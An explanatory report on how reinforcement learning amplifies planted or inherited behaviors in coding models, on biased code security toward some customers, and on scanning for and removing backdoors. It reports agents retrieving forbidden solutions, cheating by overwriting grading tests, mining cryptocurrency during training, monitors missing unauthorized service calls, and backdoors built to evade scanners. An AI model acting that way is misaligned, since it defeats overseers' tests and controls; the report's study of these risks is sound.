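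*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,174 runs in which coding agents had network access and the project's history but were told not to retrieve the original solution. The agents retrieved it in 16 percent of the runs. If a training environment allows this, RL can reinforce the behavior even if no attacker planted anything.

### Why one success in four counts for so much

Both models trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose that a model makes four attempts at a hard question. One attempt consults the service, gets the answer right and earns a reward of 1. The other three are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the advantages are

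$$A_{\text{service}} = \frac{1-0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \qquad A_{\text{others}} = \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

Training makes the attempt that consulted the service more likely and the other three less likely. The exact values depend on how the standard deviation is handled, but the signs are the same in all three methods described here. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) computes the standard deviation as above, dividing by the number of attempts. Dividing by one less than that number gives +1.5 and −0.5. Cursor leaves out the standard deviation, which would give +0.75 and −0.25.

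The result changes if the attempt that consults the service does no better than the rest:

| Outcome of the four attempts | Advantage of the attempt that consults the service | Advantage of each other attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Only that attempt succeeds | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| All four succeed | 0 | 0 |
| Only that attempt fails | −1.73 | +0.58 |

The same reasoning works for any behavior. Let $q$ be the share of attempts that show it, $p_1$ the average reward of those attempts, and $p_0$ the average reward of the others. In a large group, the mean reward is $q p_1 + (1-q) p_0$. Before any division by the standard deviation, the average advantage of attempts with the behavior is

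$$p_1 - \big(q p_1 + (1-q)p_0\big) = (1-q)(p_1 - p_0)$$

The sign depends only on whether attempts with the behavior earn more than attempts without it. This leads to the rule that Lai and colleagues state: RL amplifies behavior that raises the reward, does not amplify behavior unrelated to the reward, and suppresses behavior that lowers it. The factor $1-q$ also means that the push fades as the behavior becomes normal. In the Qwen3-8B run, the advantage of consulting the service appeared around step 80, well before the habit became common, and narrowed after step 200. (The paper also puts the rate at exactly zero for the first 144 steps. That can't be literally true, because an attempt that never happens has no advantage.)

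RL of this kind can reinforce only what the model does during its attempts. At a rate of 0.2 percent, fewer than one in 100 groups of four attempts would contain the behavior. This probably explains both the long delay and the team's finding that 600 steps of the same RL failed to amplify a more weakly planted version of the behavior.

That failure matters for inherited behavior. Like Boisvert's team, Lai and colleagues planted the habit immediately before RL, so a developer's own supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had no chance to weaken it first. But nobody knows how weak a habit must be for RL not to amplify it, and a short test can miss a habit that RL will amplify as easily as one that it won't.

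### How well the rule holds

Lai and colleagues directly tested only the first part of the rule, that rewarded behavior grows. They infer the rest from how the method works. Other experiments broadly support the rule but also show exceptions.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on math problems whose solutions came in several recognizable styles. RL then narrowed the models' answers to one style they had already learned. Before RL, 62 percent of one small model's answers used one style and 28 percent used a more accurate one. The more accurate style became dominant during the first pass through the RL questions.

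When the researchers doubled the pretraining data in the less accurate style, the mix of answers before RL was similar, but RL settled on the less accurate style and overall accuracy fell. RL usually settled on the best-scoring behavior in these experiments, but not always. Differences in pretraining can affect the outcome even when the mix of answers before RL looks similar.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase. They tried many phrases in separate runs. Rare phrases spread if they usually accompanied correct answers and faded if they usually accompanied wrong ones, even though the checker would have accepted those wrong answers. An extra reward may therefore not be enough to spread a rare behavior if that behavior conflicts with everything else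 the model is learning.

The middle part of the rule, about behavior unrelated to the reward, matters most for insecure code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment with programming tests that let some wrong programs pass. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps of RL. The nearly constant attack success rates in the October experiments are also consistent with this part of the rule, since the planted actions earned no extra reward.

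Random rewards may be an exception, since by definition no behavior earns more than another under them. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 percentage points on a math benchmark after RL with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses one possible explanation, which is that limiting how much each update can change the model may favor answers that were already likely. Others suspect that the model had seen the benchmark's questions before.

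The gains also depend on the model and the training questions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports gains for Qwen2.5-Math when the training questions were mathematical, but little or none with general chat prompts. If the first explanation is right, the effect would strengthen common behaviors, such as a model's usual way of writing database code, but would be less likely to preserve a backdoor that almost never appears.

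Inherited behavior can also grow stronger without an attacker. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from example sessions, 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. During RL, the models could cheat by overwriting the tests that graded them. Two began to do so within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. A company that trains its model on another model's sessions could unknowingly pass on such a habit and then strengthen it through RL.

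### Insecure code that earned no reward

Lai and colleagues also changed what the models wrote without consulting the service. In one experiment, the service's replies included the correct answer along with example code open to shell injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the computer. The models copied the example into their answers. When Qwen3-8B answered unseen programming prompts without the service, RL raised its rate of such insecure code from 6 to 72 percent. The rate stayed at 2 percent in a control model with no planted habit.

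The effect was smaller when the planted habit was weaker. It was also smaller in Nemotron-3-Nano, an open-weight model from NVIDIA, where the largest increase was from 12 to 22 percent. The team checked for only one kind of flaw, so these rates don't measure how secure the code is overall.

Qwen3-8B inherited its habit of consulting the service from its base model, but this insecure code came from the service's replies during RL. The experiment therefore doesn't show RL strengthening a downloaded model's existing tendency to write insecure code.

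The vulnerable code earned no reward, but it appeared in the same attempts as the correct answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, explains that the method gives every token in an attempt the same advantage when it scores only the final result. Training can therefore make anything that regularly accompanies a correct answer more common, whether or not it helped produce that answer. Unrewarded behavior avoids this effect only if it is no more common in high-scoring attempts than in low-scoring ones.

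The same approach made Qwen3-8B favor a particular brand of 3D printer, which it mentioned in 68 percent of its answers to unseen questions, up from 7 percent. Haiku refused to copy the promotional text, and in one reply described the text as an apparent attempt to make it advertise a product. The researchers credit Haiku's safety training, but that training did not stop Haiku from sending questions to the service. The paper gives no result for Haiku with the vulnerable code, which looks like ordinary example code and might arouse less suspicion than an advertisement.

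### What the monitors missed

The team tested whether existing tools would detect the habit during training by running Llama Guard 3, a standard safety filter from Meta, on 409 answers from Haiku's RL run. It flagged 13 as unsafe, none of which was a call to the outside service. The filter is meant to detect harmful content such as threats or abuse, which a request to a web address doesn't contain.

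An AI auditor told to look for unauthorized outside requests did little better. Even after the researchers refined its instructions several times, only 1 of its 22 flags was correct. The paper does not give the number of outside calls in the sample, so it's unclear how many the auditor missed. If most attempts in the sampled run used the service, 22 answers picked at random would probably have included more than one call.

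These failures reflect the tools' limits more than how well the habit was hidden. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have caught it. They also mention an incident at Alibaba in which an agent called ROME began mining cryptocurrency during RL. Alerts from the cloud service's firewall revealed the mining, which the training run's monitoring had missed.

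### Would RL remove a bias against certain customers?

The rule suggests an answer for requester-dependent code security, where a model may write more secure code for some customers than for others. What follows is an inference, because nobody seems to have published an experiment that measured such a bias before and after RL.

Suppose a base model writes weaker code for a Tibetan bank than for other customers, and a company trains it with a reward that checks only whether the program passes its tests. According to *AuraForge*, existing training collections for coding agents rely largely on such tests. Four programs that all pass would each have an advantage of zero, even if one leaves the bank's customer records open to anyone.

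Insecure programs often pass such tests. On a benchmark of Python projects, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol passed the functional tests on 84.4 percent of tasks but both the functional and the security tests on only 21.5 percent, so about three in four of its working programs were insecure. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes three programs that Kimi 2.6 wrote to reassemble fragments of network data. All three passed every public test, but 22 of 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded.

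The disfavored customers may also never appear in training, because a task about fixing a bug in a public code repository is unlikely to mention a Tibetan bank or a Falun Gong organization. The reward then can't correct what the model would write for them. In contrast, the triggered habit that Lai and colleagues studied grew when its trigger occurred in the ordinary training questions.

RL of this kind should therefore have little direct effect on the bias. It would discourage refusals, however, because a refusal contains no working program and gets no reward. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of CrowdStrike's requests for code for Falun Gong, so a group of four attempts would contain about two refusals. If the other two attempts passed the tests, each refusal would have an advantage of −1 and each program +1, whether or not the program was secure. If the training tasks included such customers,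 RL could remove the refusals but leave the security flaws, which customers usually don't notice.

Tests would also discourage the part of the bias that breaks programs. The code in CrowdStrike's example, a payment program for a Tibetan bank, was not valid PHP, so it would have failed the tests. If weaker code for some customers comes from general carelessness, rewarding code that works could correct some of it, but again only if similar customers appeared in training.

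### What could break the inference

The most obvious way to change the outcome is to include security tests in the reward. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with GRPO, giving an attempt a reward of 0.5 if its program worked and 1 if it was also secure. If three of four programs are secure and the fourth only works, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. The bias would then directly reduce the model's reward whenever the customer appeared.

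This RL produced modest gains over the same model after security-focused SFT. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 12.7 to 14.0 percent on one benchmark and from 32.2 to 33.9 percent on another, increases not much larger than the variation between repeated tests. One difficulty was that only about 15 percent of attempts on the first benchmark's training tasks, and about 30 percent on the second's, earned the full reward.

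The results were more encouraging on 140 tasks with kinds of flaw that had not appeared in training, where the share of working and secure programs rose from 13.6 percent after SFT to 17.9 percent after RL. The improvement might also carry over to customers who never appeared in training. But the relative gap between customers could remain even if the code improved for all of them. If training halved CrowdStrike's rates of 19 and 27.2 percent, the Tibetan customer would still get vulnerable programs 43 percent more often than the neutral one.

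General training could also have side effects that the simple rule leaves out, because all tasks share the same weights. According to the analysis in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), RL amplifies a wrong answer if a checker accepts that same answer on many prompts. If the checker accepts it on only a few, training on the other prompts makes it less likely everywhere. By analogy, a careless way of handling passwords could spread to every customer if tests seldom catch it, or disappear for every customer if it often makes programs fail.

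Security may also be related to the reward without anyone intending it. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, MiniMax 2.5 wrote a program to handle web requests that was open to 25 percent of attacks when the model worked without tests. In one setting with tests, the program passed every test but was open to 42 percent of attacks, apparently because the model introduced new weaknesses while changing the code to pass. In another setting with tests, the rate was again 25 percent. These results come from an agent revising a program, not from RL, but if insecure programs pass more often during RL, RL will favor them.

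A reward for short code could have the same effect, because checking a user's input or login takes extra lines. When Cursor trained Composer 2, it rewarded concise code along with correctness and good engineering. If two programs both pass their tests, the one without a security check might score slightly higher.

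## Testing for inherited behavior, removing it and restricting its sources, to December 2026

The published tests of whether the security of a model's code depends on who requests it left out much of what readers needed to judge them, such as results for the controls and the number of answers behind each figure. A better test could use existing technology to give a model the same programming tasks, with the same files, tools and settings, and change only the customer's name. A bank in Tibet should be compared with a bank somewhere else, because mentioning a bank may change the code by itself.

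### Controls, refusals and blind grading

The meaning of a difference in code quality depends on which other customers the test uses for comparison. Customers from obscure but uncontroversial places show whether the model writes worse code for anyone who rarely appears in its training data. Groups that are politically sensitive outside China show whether it writes worse code for politically sensitive customers in general.

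American models need testing with the same prompts, because they have political sensitivities too. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board of ten commercial models, most of them American. On average, they refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism in countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14 percent in freer ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for protest flyers about each of three leaders: Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and Thailand's king. If the test's only sensitive subjects had been Chinese, Claude's refusals would have looked like a bias about China.

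Testers should sort the answers into refusals, programs that don't work, working programs with a security flaw, and working programs without one. They should then compare the code only on tasks that the model attempted for both customers. Otherwise, a model that refuses the riskiest tasks for one customer will appear to write safer code for that customer.

Whoever grades the code should not know who it was for. Models often write the customer's name into the program, such as in a page title or a comment, so hiding the prompt isn't enough. Testers can replace every name with the same placeholder before grading. They can also attack the running program, since an attack succeeds or fails regardless of the name.

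A company also has to test its finished agent alongside the base model, to see whether its own training removed, kept or introduced a gap between customers. It should test the agent exactly as customers will use it, because even compressing a model to save memory can change its behavior.

### How many answers the test needs

Suppose that the true vulnerability rates are the ones CrowdStrike published, 19 percent with no requester named and 27.2 percent for an industrial control system in Tibet. The usual formula gives the number of independent answers needed in each group:

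$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.19 \times 0.81 + 0.272 \times 0.728\big)}{(0.272-0.19)^2} \approx 410$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (its power). CrowdStrike's design had only 250 answers per group.

Giving a model 410 different tasks once each is better than giving it 50 tasks eight times each. If it gives five answers per task and those answers have a correlation of 0.5, each carries a third as much information as an independent answer. Comparing customers task by task recovers some of the lost information.

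The number of answers needed also depends on the number of comparisons. Testing 120 requesters against one baseline requires about 1,000 answers per group to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 percent. If the testers choose three comparisons in advance, about 550 per group are enough. They can still look at other requesters, but should treat any surprising result as a reason to run a new test.

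Showing that training removed a gap takes more data than finding one. The company has to show that the gap is smaller in the agent than in the base. Finding no significant difference in the agent isn't enough, because a small test often misses a real one. If the agent's true rate is 19 percent for both customers, this takes about 770 answers in each of four groups, or nearly 3,100 in total. That is feasible, since CrowdStrike ran 30,250 prompts through each model.

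Such a test can find a bias that someone already suspects, but it is nearly useless against a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because the testers would have to find the trigger by chance. Three tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about 33 trillion sequences, and sending a wrong sequence 410 times reveals no more than sending it once.

### Scanning for an unknown trigger

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that looks for triggers without prior information about them or their effects. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the poisoned examples used to train them. The scanner gives a model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, and the model fills in the rest, often with text close to its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings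 and collects the phrases that keep recurring.

The scanner then puts those phrases in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and its answers differ from those it would otherwise give. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes what the model does.

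The team tested the scanner on the two behaviors from *Sleeper Agents*. It found working triggers in 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed phrase and in 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because in many of the models part of it was enough to set off the behavior. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that worked but did not resemble the real trigger.

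These are good results for a method with so few assumptions, but they don't yet justify trusting a scan of a commercial base model. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, compared with about a trillion in Kimi K2.5. The researchers installed nearly all the backdoors themselves through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and did not report scans after further training. A model might forget the poisoned examples during later training but keep the backdoor. A backdoor learned during pretraining might also leave less poisoned data to extract.

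Zero false alarms in 13 models is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 20 percent. Even a much lower rate would be a nuisance if backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of clean models, about 11 of every 12 flagged models would be clean. However, the scanner recovers a candidate trigger, so a person can at least test it.

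The scanner wouldn't settle the dispute about Chinese models. It flags a model for insecure code only if a candidate phrase more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code. CrowdStrike's Tibet result was a rise of 43 percent, so the scanner would pass the model even if it tried the right phrase. It would probably never try that phrase, because a model with an accidental bias has no poisoned examples to leak.

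Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger might depend on context instead of a fixed phrase, and that an attacker could train a backdoor not to respond to approximate versions of its trigger. Microsoft's announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), adds that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The announcement recommends using the scanner as one defense among several.

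### Comparing the suspect with a trusted model

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use a method that doesn't depend on memorized examples. They train a trusted model, using only ordinary prompts, to imitate the suspect model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. The trusted model learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but not the hidden part, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

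The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. Prompts related to a trigger also stand out, so an examiner doesn't have to guess the trigger itself. One model's backdoor responded to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter, and ordinary prompts about Harry Potter were enough to reveal an anomaly.

The size of the signal depended heavily on whether someone had planted the behavior. The researchers measured how many standard deviations the mismatch between the two models lay above its level on ordinary prompts:

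| Suspect model | Prompts tested | Standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models with planted backdoors | Containing the trigger | 7 to 205 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Politically sensitive in China | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Politically sensitive in China | 0.9 |

The team counts anything above 1.645 as unusual. DeepSeek's result in the table is below that threshold, though another way of calculating the mismatch gives 1.8, slightly above it. Haselhorst and colleagues add that the comparison can't show whether anyone installed the censorship on purpose. Two models that handle refusals differently will differ somewhat on sensitive prompts anyway.

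The method is more practical for a downloaded base model than the weight-reading methods that need an earlier version of the suspect model, because the trusted model can come from a different source. It was tested only on suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It doesn't cover behavior that appears on ordinary prompts, because the trusted model would learn to imitate that too.

Attackers may also design backdoors to evade any published scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this with one backdoor, in the Harry Potter model. Training the model to avoid detection weakened the backdoor, which then worked on only 13 to 48 percent of triggered prompts. But an attacker can evade the method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* without weakening the backdoor. That method recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoors but from none of 16 built to defeat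 it.

The trigger can be hard to find even when the harmful action is known in advance. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the action to triggers defined by meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A company can reasonably use scanners to look for known kinds of backdoor, but a clean scan doesn't show that a model has no backdoors.

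### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company might instead try to remove any backdoor without identifying it. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues tested a two-step procedure on tool-using agents built from Qwen3-8B. The defender first installs a second backdoor with a known trigger. The defender then trains the agent to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

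The researchers ran 115 experiments with different pairs of backdoors. The original backdoors had harmful effects such as deleting files, transferring money or sending data out. Installing the second backdoor erased the original in about 56 percent of the experiments. The paper's figures for the other outcomes also appear to be percentages of the total. The original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action in 19 percent, while the original backdoor partly survived in 10 percent and persisted in 15 percent.

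The second step removed most of what remained. The team tried two versions of it:

| What the agent learned to do when the known trigger appeared | Runs in which the original attack then succeeded less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| Complete the user's task as normal | 21 of 22 |
| Say that it recognized the trigger, decline the harmful action and continue | 14 of 18 |

Completing the task as normal lowered the agents' success on ordinary work by about four percentage points. Some of these 40 runs presumably began with the original backdoor already erased, so the totals probably overstate how well the procedure worked on backdoors that were still active. It's also hard to tell how much of the first step's success came from the second backdoor rather than from the extra training. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, clean SFT alone disabled a backdoor on 80 to 93 percent of triggered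 inputs.

An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When an agent already had two to four, researchers erased only about 36 percent of them by installing another. Removing the new one still brought the success rates of 19 of the 21 original attacks below 5 percent. Even when the researchers directly removed one of the planted backdoors, as if they knew its trigger, 8 of 60 results for the others still showed success rates above 5 percent.

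The original backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations or two languages. This result is of limited use to a defender, who doesn't know the type of an unknown trigger. The researchers had also trained the agent to announce all triggers of one type with the same phrase, which may be why one backdoor overwrote the other. A real attacker would have no reason to make the agent announce a trigger, and even less reason to use the defender's phrase.

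The agents also still seemed to recognize the original trigger to some extent. Huang and colleagues used a tool that estimates which words a model's internal state favors at each layer. In one decontaminated agent, the final layers favored the normal answer, but words related to the old trigger still ranked among the top ten at intermediate layers.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) helps explain how this is possible. It studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger, and found that the internal features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Training can therefore break the link between recognizing a trigger and acting on it without erasing the recognition. The danger of leftover recognition depends on how easily later training could restore that link. In the 2022 image-classifier experiments, an attacker could quickly restore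 a removed backdoor.

### Why this may not work on a bias

Huang's team removed backdoors that each linked a trigger to one action and worked nearly every time before removal. A bias in code security has no single action to unlearn. The model might leave out a login check in one program and mishandle a password in another, and it makes the same mistakes for everyone else, but less often. The names that trigger the bias are also ordinary words that appear in many harmless documents, so the model's response to them may be spread over much of what it learned in training.

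It is also harder to confirm that a bias has been removed. A drop in attack success from 100 percent to below 5 percent is obvious after a few dozen trials. If training halved CrowdStrike's 8.2-point gap, a company would need about 1,550 independent answers per customer to detect the remaining gap. With fewer, it could easily conclude that the bias was gone.

The closest evidence comes from attempts to remove political censorship that researchers did not plant. Perplexity used a dataset covering 300 censored topics to make R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it released in February 2025. On its model page, *R1 1776*, the company describes a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, judged by people and language models, and calls the result "unbiased, accurate, and factual".

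Outsiders soon found exceptions. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Perplexity's free version answered many contentious questions with more nuance in English, but that its answers in Chinese had hardly changed. When asked about Taiwan in Chinese, it still answered that the island was an inalienable part of China. The article's examples show that the retraining was incomplete, but it gives no rates to measure how incomplete.

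Rager and colleagues found that compressing a 70-billion-parameter version, by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, made it refuse ten groups of politically sensitive topics that it did not refuse at full precision. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's live service had been running the compressed version, while its developers had evaluated the uncompressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. The China Media Project published its tests in March, so compression might explain some of its results.

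Rounding the weights can't teach a model political refusals, so the refusals must have survived the retraining in some form. The retraining apparently suppressed them so weakly that rounding errors could bring them back. Similarly, pirate-style training suppressed the Llama backdoors, and later training restored them. A company that removes a behavior from its agent should test for it again after every later change, including compression.

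None of these audits tested R1-1776's code, so nobody has shown whether removing censorship also removes a difference in code security.

### What official evaluations measure

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated several Chinese models, but its published results do not include a test of whether the code these models write varies with the customer.

In its first evaluation, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's models trailed in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking for skills in areas such as programming and hacking, and for censorship in four languages. The model was about as censored in Chinese as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but relatively uncensored in English,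 Spanish and Arabic.

The 2026 evaluations focused on capability. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested whether Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. It was significantly weaker than the best American models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Whether a model will attack other people's systems is weak evidence of whether it writes secure programs for its own users.

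CAISI is nevertheless well placed to settle the question about code. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own rented hardware, reproduced one of the developer's scores to check its setup, and committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Doing the same in a test of code would address the suspicion that CrowdStrike picked its most striking comparison. CAISI also doesn't sell security products or a service for removing bias.

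### Bans and the arguments over them

American restrictions so far mostly cover the government's own use. In June 2026, Booz Allen wrote that the Department of War and some other agencies had already banned Chinese AI models from government systems, for both employees and contractors. The October order against DeepSeek applies to federal civilian agencies. Members of Congress have also proposed bills, including one from Darin LaHood to keep DeepSeek off government devices.

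Booz Allen goes further, proposing that the United States "default-block" Chinese and other untrusted models from all government and critical-infrastructure use, including developing software for those systems. It recommends only that ordinary companies keep untrusted foreign models away from sensitive programming unless someone has tested the models independently, a contract controls their use, and the company monitors them continuously.

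Booz Allen admits that it has no proof of intent, but its argument doesn't require any. It compares Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American telephone networks bought because it was cheap. Replacing that equipment has cost billions of dollars and was still under way in 2026. Booz Allen expects code from Chinese models to spread faster and be far more expensive to replace, so it wants the government to act before the evidence is complete. It also argues that a ban would match China's own policy of keeping American models out of its government.

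The argument about cost is the strongest of these. Switching to a different model is usually easier than auditing years of code that the old one wrote. The comparison with Huawei is imperfect because a manufacturer can keep changing equipment through updates, whereas a model's publisher can't alter weights that a company has already downloaded. The code a model writes is readable, unlike its weights, so Booz Allen exaggerates when it calls such code "untraceable and unmitigable". Symmetry may matter in trade policy, but it isn't evidence that a model is unsafe.

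Booz Allen's standard is also hard to apply. It would exclude models "that cannot be proven trustworthy and reliable", but no existing test can prove that a model has no backdoor, so the standard would exclude American models too if it were applied consistently. If it were applied only to Chinese models, it would still have excluded Kimi K2.5, which had the lowest vulnerability score in the firm's own comparison.

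Lukasz Olejnik objects to generalizing from these four models to Chinese models as a whole. A ban by country depends on that generalization, unless the government justifies the ban on other grounds. The results for the four models ranged from no change in Kimi's score to a 130 percent rise in Qwen3-Coder's, which suggests judging each model separately.

Judging models by test results also has a weakness, because a model with a well-hidden backdoor would pass. For a weapons system, a government might reasonably refuse software from a rival state even if every test came back clean. That decision depends on who could have tampered with the model and how much damage a mistake would do, and the published findings on code security offer little help with either question.

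### Whether a country-of-origin rule reaches derived models

A rule based on country of origin has to define the origin of a model that several developers trained in turn. Three plausible definitions give different results for models that already exist:

| Model | Is the latest developer Chinese? | Are the original weights Chinese? | Did a Chinese model supply weights or training answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
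| Cursor's Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity's R1-1776, at full size | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama 2 after training on Chinese state news | No | No | No |

A rule about original weights would not cover the distilled R1, whose weights began as Meta's Llama 3.3, even though CrowdStrike reported stronger biases in it than in the full R1. A rule about the latest developer would not cover it either if an American company trained it further and sold it under a new name. Similar products already exist. Bespoke Labs, a Californian company, trained a model using DeepSeek-R1, and the China Media Project found that it described Taiwan as an integral part of China in both English and Chinese.

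The last row comes from an experiment in *Nature* that Osmonbekov describes. Researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. Nearly 80 percent of the time, it then gave an answer more favorable to Beijing than the original model did. Public training datasets already contain similar text, so an American model can acquire some of the same political behavior even if nobody chooses a Chinese supplier. Llama 4 Maverick, another open-weight model from Meta, refused all five of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers criticizing Xi.

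The broadest definition would cover the first three models but would be difficult to enforce. Text from Chinese models is spreading online, and a developer may not know that its training data contains some. The October order against DeepSeek refers to anything developed with the company's products, which could be read to include distilled models and perhaps even programs that DeepSeek wrote. Booz Allen asks contractors to trace the origins of all their software, but it doesn't mention models that learned from a Chinese model's answers.

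All three definitions depend on information that sellers don't always give. Cursor did not name Composer 2's base model at launch, and a government buyer who asked only where the company was located would have approved Composer 2. To apply even the narrower rule about original weights, an agency would have to require each seller to name the base model. To apply the broader rule, it would also need a list of the models that generated the training examples, and few developers publish one.
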